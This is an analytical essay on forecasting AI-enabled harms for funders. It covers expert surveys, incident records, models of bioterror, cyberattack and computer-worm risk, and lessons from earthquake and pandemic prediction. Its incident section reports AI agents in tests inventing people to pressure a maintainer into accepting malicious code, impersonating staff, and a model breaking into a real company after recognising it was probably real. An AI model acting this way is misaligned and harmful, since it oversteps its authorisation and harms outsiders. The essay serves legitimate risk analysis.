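The rules also excluded attacks by ordinary criminals, attacks that defenders blocked, and anything in unlisted countries such as Poland or Spain. These exclusions made the question easier to judge but less useful to defenders, because a hospital that can't treat patients has the same problem whether the attacker works for a government or a gang, and whether or not the phishing email was written with a chatbot.

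If the risk was constant, 4% over this period is about 7% a year. That is well above the 1% at which permanent protection paid for itself in the earlier power-grid example, but that example assumed an attack causing $10 billion in damage. The RAND question would have resolved the same way for a national blackout as for a two-hour failure of a ticketing system, so to use the forecast, a funder would also need a forecast of how large the damage would be.

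### What an expert panel expects

In a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a larger harm, an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts. The last two rows of this table show the products of these medians.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
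|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| If it happens, chance that it comes by 2031 | 25% | 25% |
| If it happens, chance that it comes by 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| Implied chance by 2031 | about 16% | about 18% |
| Implied chance by 2035 | 31% | 35% |

The experts' forecasts therefore imply a risk of roughly 3% a year until 2031. This is approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the individual experts' products. Members of the public gave a lower median forecast of 35% by 2050.

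A single airliner crash could meet the fifty-death condition, but few disasters of any kind meet the $100 billion one. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The 16% forecast covers all these causes together, so it is a good reason to spend something on safety but gives little guidance on which layer to fund.

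Axios reported in autumn 2026 that industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they meant an event as large as the one in FRI's survey, they were far more pessimistic than the panel, whose figures imply about a 3% chance in a year. But they could have meant something much smaller, and nobody can compare the two forecasts without a definition and a probability.

FRI also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it is rapid. FRI describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. As the earlier arithmetic on rare events showed, nobody can check probabilities this small by waiting to see what happens.

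The median expert in the same survey forecast that reported losses from cybercrime would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI puts the 2025 losses at nearly $21 billion, and people will soon be able to check the forecast for 2026. Because it measures money rather than news stories, a large theft counts for more than a small one. The measure still depends on victims reporting their losses, and it includes much crime unrelated to AI. But if a panel gets several years of such figures right, people will have some reason to trust its judgment about larger harms.

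### Three incidents in hindsight

Another way to judge forecasting is to start with incidents that surprised people and ask what a forecaster could have said beforehand.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI to carry out an espionage campaign. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, including finding ways in and taking data. AI-assisted hacking in general was no surprise by then. RAND's background notes cite an October 2025 survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack within the past year. The RAND question opened about five weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, which its notes describe, so forecasts on it could not have predicted the campaign. The question also excluded pure espionage, so the campaign would not have counted.

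The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 is a clearer failure of foresight. The agents' behaviour went well beyond what the institute had anticipated, even though it employs people to study what AI agents might do. The people who set up the test were as well placed as anyone to forecast the incident.

The remaining case is an OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government site. Predicting that an AI model would break into some organisation's computers is much easier than predicting which organisation. The same trade-off applies to all three incidents:

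| Incident | A question broad enough to catch it | A question that describes it closely |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Will a state use AI to help with a hacking campaign? | Will a Chinese group use Anthropic's AI to do most of the work in an espionage campaign? |
| Security institute's test | Will an AI agent under test act against outsiders? | Will an agent invent several people to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code? |
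| Australian site | Will an AI model break into an organisation's computers? | Will an OpenAI model break into this particular government site? |

A well-informed forecaster could have given high probabilities to the questions in the middle column. Almost anyone would have given tiny probabilities to the questions in the right column, and would have been justified, because thousands of equally odd incidents could have happened and didn't.

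The broad questions would have been useful enough, without anyone predicting the invented people. Suppose someone at the institute had put the chance of an agent acting against outsiders at only 10%. Limiting which websites the agents could reach would still have been worth doing by the cost-loss rule, because it would have been a small burden compared with the harm the agents might do. A more detailed forecast might have helped the software maintainer, who had no reason to expect a campaign of this kind, but nobody could have known which maintainer to warn.

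Broad forecasts also become easier after the first incident, because forecasters then have a base rate. After the Hugging Face break-in, a forecaster who expected more incidents of the same general kind would have been right. The AI Incident Database has an entry, dated 30 July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was taking part in a security test and broke into the systems of a real company whose web address happened to match that of a fictional target. In four runs, the model carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. Another entry describes agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs that tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff.

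None of the three incidents would have counted towards the more formal forecasting questions from FRI and RAND. FRI's required 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and RAND's required a state actor and a disruption to infrastructure. The AI Incident Database's annual total would count each incident the same as the fake vet's bill. Funders who want to learn from incidents like these need questions about smaller events, such as how many AI agents under test will reach a system that their operators had not authorised.

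### Why specific incidents are hard to forecast

A forecaster can correctly predict an event and still have the question resolve against them because people disagree about what caused it. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a disruption of the US National Security Agency's classified network that happened during software patching, which AI-assisted security research had reportedly prompted. An AI system contributed to the decision to patch, but people did the patching, and the flaw may have needed fixing however they learned of it. RAND's rules would have excluded a similar case if a defensive measure alone caused the disruption.

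It can be hard to settle whether AI caused an incident, even a serious one. Atherton's list for May to July includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. To decide whether AI caused the deaths, a judge would need to know whether the strike would have gone ahead without the system, and the people who know may not be allowed to say. Question writers can reduce such disputes by naming a judge and a source in advance, but forecasters are then predicting what that source will report, which may differ from what happened.

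Unlike a storm, a criminal may change course when people prepare. Suppose a gang plans to attack one of two hospitals, and forecasters correctly give the first an 80% chance of being the target. If the defenders send all their extra staff there, the gang can attack the second hospital instead. A forecast that was accurate when it was made can therefore become misleading once defenders act on it.

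This matters most for forecasts that are public and specific. Defenders can keep a forecast secret, or they can protect both hospitals, which requires knowing only the overall risk. Many criminals are also less adaptable than the example suggests. Atherton describes scammers using the same template in one country after another, changing only the local celebrity or doctor they imitate. Forecasters should find it easier to predict next year's volume of such scams than the next target of a skilled state hacking group. Accidents don't adapt to defences, although the AI systems that cause them change every few months.

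A forecast can score badly because it helped prevent the incident it warned of. If forecasters give an attack on a water company a 30% chance, and the company responds with repairs that reduce the chance to 5%, the attack will probably not happen. The forecasters will then get a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while someone who ignored the danger and said 5% will get 0.0025.

Real incidents can have the same effect as warnings. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its autonomous driving and regulators opened investigations. Abraham and colleagues found that the database's self-driving car incidents returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months of such crises. A forecast that extended the trend from the worst months would have been far too high. The adjusted level of deepfake incidents, by contrast, stayed high for 43 months. Thousands of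 people had copies of the software, and no company could withdraw it.

Conditional forecasts partly solve this. If the forecasters give a 30% chance of an attack without repairs and 5% with them, the company's decision determines which forecast to score. Asking about attempted attacks as well as successful ones also helps. If the company's staff record ten attempts and block them all, the forecasters were right about the danger and the company was right to act. RAND's question did not count blocked attacks, so it left out the cases where a warning would have helped most.

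The hackathon team's model can't show that a new kind of failure has appeared, because it assumes that recent trends in the number and mix of incidents will continue and divides each year's total among seven fixed types. None of the seven is specifically for AI agents. Atherton noticed a pronounced cluster of agent incidents between February and April 2026, including agents that deleted a company's production database and a family's photos. The model can count such incidents only under an existing type, such as system failures.

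People who write forecasting questions have a similar difficulty. FRI's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count, because the question covered only first public releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

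Broader wording would have covered this event, but it would also have led to more arguments about what counts. It still wouldn't provide a base rate for a kind of attack that has never happened. Forecasters can instead divide such an attack into steps, as researchers do when they model biological and cyber risks, and look for evidence on each step. For example, even if no criminal has ever used AI to shut down a power grid, people have been stealing passwords and getting past network defences for decades.

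## Estimating the risk of AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks

There is no record of a lone terrorist using AI to start an epidemic, so researchers can't estimate the risk from past frequency. They can instead multiply estimates of how many people know enough biology to make a virus, what fraction of them might try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill. The result doesn't predict any particular attack, but funders can use it to see how much a safeguard might reduce the risk and which assumptions matter most.

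### A lone attacker with a virus

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It compares a baseline with a future in which AI systems can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, without new safeguards. Righetti defines the laboratory capability as AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates in a randomised trial to make a virus as complex as influenza.

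These are Righetti's best guesses. Where there are two figures, the second is for the future with AI.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science, engineering and maths graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Share of those whom nobody would stop | 67% | 33% | 33% |
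| Chance that a capable person tries in a given year | 0.3 in a million (both) | 0.03, 0.06 in a million | 0.01, 0.02 in a million |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but the totals fit better if it is the share who get through.)

For biologists without AI, the calculation is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% ≈ 20,000 people
20,000 × 0.3 in a million ≈ 0.006 attacks a year

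Repeating this for each group gives the expected number of attacks a year:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.0060 | 0.012 |
| Graduates | 0.0020 | 0.044 |
| Other people | 0.0007 | 0.013 |
| Total | 0.0087 | 0.069 |

That is one attack every 115 years without AI and one about every 15 years with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which makes the annual risk of an epidemic about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. The report's own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, are lower because they are medians from simulations that draw each input from a range of values.

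Righetti's central guess is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. In the simulations, the median number of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the difference at roughly $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

The breakdown by group is more useful to a funder than the total. Without AI, biologists account for about 70% of the attacks, so checks on laboratory workers would cover most of the risk. With AI, science graduates account for more than 60%, and most of them have never worked in a laboratory that could check them. This makes barriers that apply to everyone, such as DNA screening, much more important.

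The total is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and its lower end equals the best guess without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These are fairly close to Righetti's estimates, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had made their estimates independently.

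The least reliable input to a risk estimate is probably the chance that a capable person attempts an attack. If that chance were ten times lower for every group, the risk would be ten times lower too, but researchers can't measure it by surveying future attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says the base rate of attempted, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so experts must reason about attacks that haven't happened.

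### What experts thought a test result would mean

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the overall risk, and then how it would change if AI systems passed a certain test. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) took this approach for FRI in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

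The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the test until after 2030. When the researchers ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. These forecasts were too late by more than five years, even though AI capabilities should be much easier to forecast than epidemics.

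The early result also provides a check on the conditional forecast. If passing the test raises the risk to 1.5%, forecasters who knew about o3 should have given something close to that. But when FRI later surveyed a different group of 77 people, their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps they expected safeguards to work, or perhaps the two groups had different views. People asked to imagine AI passing a hard test may also picture a more dangerous world than the one they are in when it happens. A funder should be careful about assuming that forecasters will raise their estimates as much as their conditional forecasts imply.

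Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if the best models stayed closed and were protected against jailbreaking, and if major economies legally required DNA screening. The safeguards would therefore remove about 90% of the risk added by AI.

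That figure is for all these measures together, so a funder who can support only one needs to know how much each contributes. The conditions are also hard to meet. The US has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, but the experts assumed rules in all the major economies. Downloadable models are also only months behind closed ones, so the relevant abilities probably wouldn't stay limited to closed models for long.

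### Testing one step in a laboratory

Researchers can run experiments on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, though not on epidemics themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

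Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but nine successes were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI making success four times less likely to making it 2.6 times more likely.

The trial found some signs of smaller benefits. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

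FRI had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
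| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest in both columns, and the virologists were furthest away. However, a risk model requires an estimate of how much AI changes the success rate, and the virologists were closer on that. Their medians imply that AI would increase the rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The groups were too small for either comparison to be a good reason to prefer one kind of forecaster.

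Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and again forecast the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%. These changes seem like a reasonable reaction to one trial of one step. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

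The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI models. That is cheap for evidence that made several experts revise their views. But AI companies released four new leading models during the trial.

The trial's results may no longer hold. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examines the participants' conversations with the 2025 models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so if bad advice held participants back, and not just poor manual skill, a repeat of the trial could turn out quite differently. The forecasters expect only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may well be too low, because the earlier panel badly underestimated progress on the virology test.

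Other biosecurity researchers already think people rely too much on beginners' lack of practical skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, calls this reliance a weak security strategy. In a separate on-screen study, Scale Labs and its partners found that non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several biology tests. But these tests leave out laboratory work, which is why the trial surprised so many people.

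METR's author concludes that researchers should run such trials about every six months, and that AI companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good filters take months to develop. The need to build early limits how much a funder can save by waiting for better evidence.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

People who model cyberattacks have much more to go on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that they can consult decades of records of software flaws and break-ins. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used such records to build nine models for the research organisation SaferAI. Each covers a different kind of attack and has four main factors:

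expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers divided an attack's chance of success into stages, using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking test problems of a given difficulty.

For one of the nine models, nine security experts answered this question in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that each expert gives a best guess and a range, following a sequence of steps meant to reduce overconfidence. A simulation then draws values from all the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

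Human experts are expensive, so for the other models the researchers had AI systems stand in for them, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the model that both groups estimated, the AI systems gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted a smaller increase in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also more confident, particularly about the most capable AI. Relying on these substitutes seems risky, since even human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

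In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. No single factor was mainly responsible. The four factors are multiplied together, so if AI raises each by 30%, the expected damage nearly triples (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). A funder who looked at only one factor might conclude that AI hardly mattered.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree. In the Delphi study, experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as attempts per attacker, than for probabilities. Better counts of attacks and attackers might therefore improve the models more than another round of expert opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on such models, describes checking estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

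### Computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya scrambled or destroyed data around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and models how much AI could increase the risk of similar attacks.

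They found that by far the hardest step for the attacker is getting what they call an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Events in 2017 support this. Somebody leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other people had used them in both worms.

Halstead and Righetti divided potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that it could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. If the results are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

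1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Adding the five classes' chances of attacking would double-count years in which more than one attacks. Multiplying the chance of a first major worm by its likely damage gives the expected damage.

They also ran a small survey with FRI. It asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round. These are their median answers for 2026:

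| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage, without the new ability | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with it | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the new ability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the forecasts of $15 billion and $10 billion. Past worms imply expected damage of around $1 billion a year. The forecasters' views on extreme events may explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such damage averages $5 trillion, that probability adds nearly $5 billion to the expected damage, about a third of the $15 billion. Hardly anyone can tell whether 0.095% is a better estimate than 0.01%, but the choice changes the expected damage by billions of dollars.

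The proportional increases are much more consistent. The new ability multiplies the risk by between about 3 and 4.5 in every comparison in the table. People who disagree about how dangerous worms are today apparently agree on roughly how much worse AI would make them. They could all be wrong, but a funder has better grounds for relying on the ratio than on either total.

The survey was much less helpful for choosing a safeguard. One option was to keep models closed and train them to refuse. The other was to give trusted defenders four months' exclusive use before anyone could download the model. The median respondent thought both would reduce the risk compared with immediate release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much and did not agree on which was better. Several doubted that four months would be enough to fix so many flaws.

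The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of browser flaws. An earlier model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti call both forecasts conservative and say it is hard to rule out that an unrestricted, downloadable version of Mythos would already meet the threshold. By September, OpenAI had rated its Astra model as having "Critical" hacking ability.

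A model also covers only the attacks its designers include. Halstead and Righetti deliberately left out worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. In June 2026, a month before their report came out, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a prototype of an AI-powered worm that adapts as it spreads. The researchers kept it inside an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American. The true risk from worms is therefore higher than the GovAI model's estimate, but refining the model's existing steps won't show by how much.

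### A week without power

A model can also show that a frightening scenario is a poor guide to spending. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to do $100 billion in damage. That is 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused so far.

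Unlike a worm, such an attack has no single hard step that AI could make easy. The attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate strikes on dozens or hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe therefore thinks the scenario is a bad trigger for expensive safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that enabled unskilled people to do all this would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. The most powerful states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them, and it is unclear how AI would change that.

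Van der Merwe considers a $10 billion attack much easier and a more useful threshold. If damage rises in proportion to disruption, even that would mean about 10 million people without power for a week, or 1,000 times the worst case on record. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. Protection against smaller attacks like this one would be useful long before anyone can black out a third of the US.

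### Using numbers that nobody can check

Major epidemics are so rare that waiting won't settle which estimate is right. Even a decade without one would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the annual risk were 0.3% as it would be if the risk were 1.5%.

The uncertainty also grows as a model gets more steps. Suppose a model multiplies four estimates, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of up to about nine (3 to the power of √4). If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the same experts supplied every estimate and share blind spots, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

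Comparisons can still be accurate despite errors of this size. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the risk by about seven whether one attack in five becomes an epidemic or only one in 50, because the share is the same with and without AI. As in the earlier hospital example, such comparisons help a funder rank safeguards against the same threat, but not choose between safeguards against different threats, such as DNA screening and faster software fixes.

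Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of the total harm. Even if Righetti's estimate of the extra harm from AI, $100 billion a year, is 100 times too high, a safeguard that halves the remaining $1 billion is still worth having if it costs $100 million a year. But a ban on downloadable models could cost the economy far more, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the harm estimate, which nobody can check.

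The best use of further money is therefore to test the inputs that could change a decision. In the worm survey, people disagreed most about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level hackers are. No experiment can settle what a state would do in a crisis, but a researcher could recruit mid-level hackers, give half of them an AI model, and count how many in each group produce an elite exploit in a secure laboratory within three months. Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with beginners in biology.

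## What other fields learned from choosing between prediction and preparedness

People who study earthquakes, pandemics, software flaws and storms have spent decades on choices between prediction and preparedness similar to the AI funder's. Predicting single events has so far failed for earthquakes and pandemics but has worked well for storms and for attacks on known software flaws.

### Earthquakes

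Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a tiny town in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about every 22 years. In 1985 scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) predicted another around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by the end of 1992. The USGS and the state installed more than 20 networks of instruments, hoping to record the earthquake in detail and to warn people shortly before it.

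The deadline passed without an earthquake, after the experiment had cost about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lessons of a Quake That Didn't Happen* (1993). The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, nearly 12 years late. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that it broke the expected stretch of the fault but the instruments had picked up no significant warning sign.

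The official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, found that the forecasters' model was too simple. It let them ignore the 1934 earthquake, which had come only 12 years after the one before. If that earthquake had happened in 1944 instead, all the gaps would have been between 20 and 24 years. Steven Ward, a scientist at UC Santa Cruz, told the Los Angeles Times that any series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is, and that the 95% should have been 32%. (Ward said this in the last month of the eight-year window, when it was much easier to be sceptical.)

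The reviewers thought the forecasters should also have allowed for the chance that their model was wrong. Suppose they had given the model a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed a 10% chance of an earthquake each year, which is roughly what later estimates suggested. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one in eight years is 57%, so the combined forecast would have been

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 57% = 76%.

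The models of AI-enabled attacks have the same weakness, because they too cover only what their designers thought to include.

Scientists and officials at Parkfield had also agreed on alert levels, the highest of which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. A magnitude 4.7 tremor triggered the highest level in October 1992. State officials alerted local governments in less than an hour, and no large earthquake followed. The reviewers still considered the alert a valuable drill, and California had already based a statewide plan on the Parkfield one.

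They also found problems that an AI company could easily repeat. People assume the highest alert level means something is very likely, so even if 37% is exactly right, they will see most such alerts as false alarms. Saying 37% instead of "about a third" also suggests more precision than the scientists had. Nobody had settled whether 37% was high enough to justify actions such as clearing dangerous buildings for a week. By the cost-loss rule, that depends on what clearing them would cost and how much loss it would prevent, so officials need to choose the alert levels and the actions together.

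In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued that the problem went far beyond Parkfield. Any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, depending on countless details of the rock across a large volume, which nobody can measure. People have claimed thousands of warning signs, from changes in groundwater to strange animal behaviour, but generally only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers set standards for a real warning sign and invited nominations, they received only 31, and none fully met the standards.

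Geller and his co-authors concluded that it would be unwise to invest heavily in looking for warning signs of earthquakes. Critics replied in *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997) that researchers should keep measuring the ground and testing predictions. That is a reasonable argument for research, but not for making public safety depend on its success. Work on prediction continues, and Communications of the ACM describes an AI system from the University of Texas that correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week ahead during a seven-month trial in one part of China. The system still needed testing elsewhere, and a hit rate means little without the number of false alarms. Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) notes that machine learning can predict laboratory earthquakes a few centimetres across, but that large and small natural earthquakes seem to start in the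 same way.

Japan went further than California by writing prediction into law. Under a 1978 act, the prime minister would announce that a great earthquake was about to hit the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, if instruments detected a warning sign. The earthquake hasn't come, and in 2017 the government effectively froze the effort to predict it, according to Government Technology. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* points out that every Japanese earthquake that killed ten or more people between 1979 and 2011 struck an area that the official map showed as low-hazard. The Japan Times (2017) called on the government to scrap the law and spend the money on disaster response.

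This is some evidence for the concern that a named threat draws attention away from others. However, the same forecast led Shizuoka, the prefecture most at risk from a Tokai earthquake, to become perhaps the best-prepared in Japan, and much of that preparation would help in any earthquake. A wrong forecast can do some good if it persuades people to take general precautions. Government Technology also found signs of complacency after 44 years of waiting.

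### Hazard maps and building codes

Geller and his co-authors did support a different kind of forecast, the amount of shaking to expect in a region over 30 to 100 years. Engineers can use this kind of rate forecast to decide how strong a building should be. USGS (2024) included the heading "Not a Prediction" in the announcement of its latest map, which shows that nearly 75% of the US could experience damaging shaking. Officials use the underlying model in building codes, and insurers use it to set premiums.

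The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that 30 years of stricter earthquake rules add about $600 million to the cost of each year's new buildings in the US and eventually save $7 billion, or about $12 for every dollar spent. The estimate doesn't measure how much of this saving comes from earthquake hazard maps. Stronger buildings would save lives even if engineers knew only roughly where earthquakes happen, which is much easier to learn than when one will happen.

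Long-run forecasts can also fail badly. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) examine the March 2011 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast. Official forecasters had given a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in part of the area within 30 years. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9 and released about 150 times as much energy. The tsunami went over ten-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

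The forecasters had assumed that an earthquake that large couldn't happen there, partly because the records contained none. But the world has fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake a decade, and instruments have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. An AI funder who designs defences around the worst incident so far would make the same mistake with an even shorter record.

Kamaishi had a $1.6 billion breakwater, but 935 people died there. Many of them had time to leave after the warning but thought the breakwater would protect them. So one bad forecast weakened two layers of defence, because it led engineers to build too small a barrier and people to trust it too much.

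Stein and colleagues want mapmakers to publish the uncertainty in their maps and to test each map against a simple alternative, such as one that spreads the hazard evenly across a region. Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* that the new US model is consistent with past shaking. This check is useful but easier to pass than a test against future shaking, because modellers already know what shaking occurred.

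### Pandemics

From 2009 to 2020, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded PREDICT, a programme that looked for dangerous animal viruses before they could spread among people. PREDICT cost about $200 million and found more than 900 previously unknown viruses. Some of the people involved then proposed the Global Virome Project, a ten-year effort to catalogue most of the world's animal viruses that might infect humans. They estimated that finding about 70% of the unknown viruses in mammals and birds would cost $1.2 billion.

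Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics*, a comment in the journal Nature, urged governments to spend on surveillance of infections in people rather than on a broad survey of viruses. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* quotes their argument that no amount of DNA sequencing can show when or where the next outbreak will start. They expected a survey to teach scientists a lot about how viruses evolve but to have little practical value against outbreaks. They argued that surveillance would catch a new disease whether or not anyone had catalogued the virus.

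Simple arithmetic supports them. The project's planners estimated that very roughly 700,000 undiscovered viruses might be able to infect people. Suppose one of these will cause the next pandemic, and scientists have a test that always flags it and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. They would have a list of about 7,000 viruses and no way to tell which one mattered. No real test is nearly that good, and nobody could afford to develop 7,000 vaccines.

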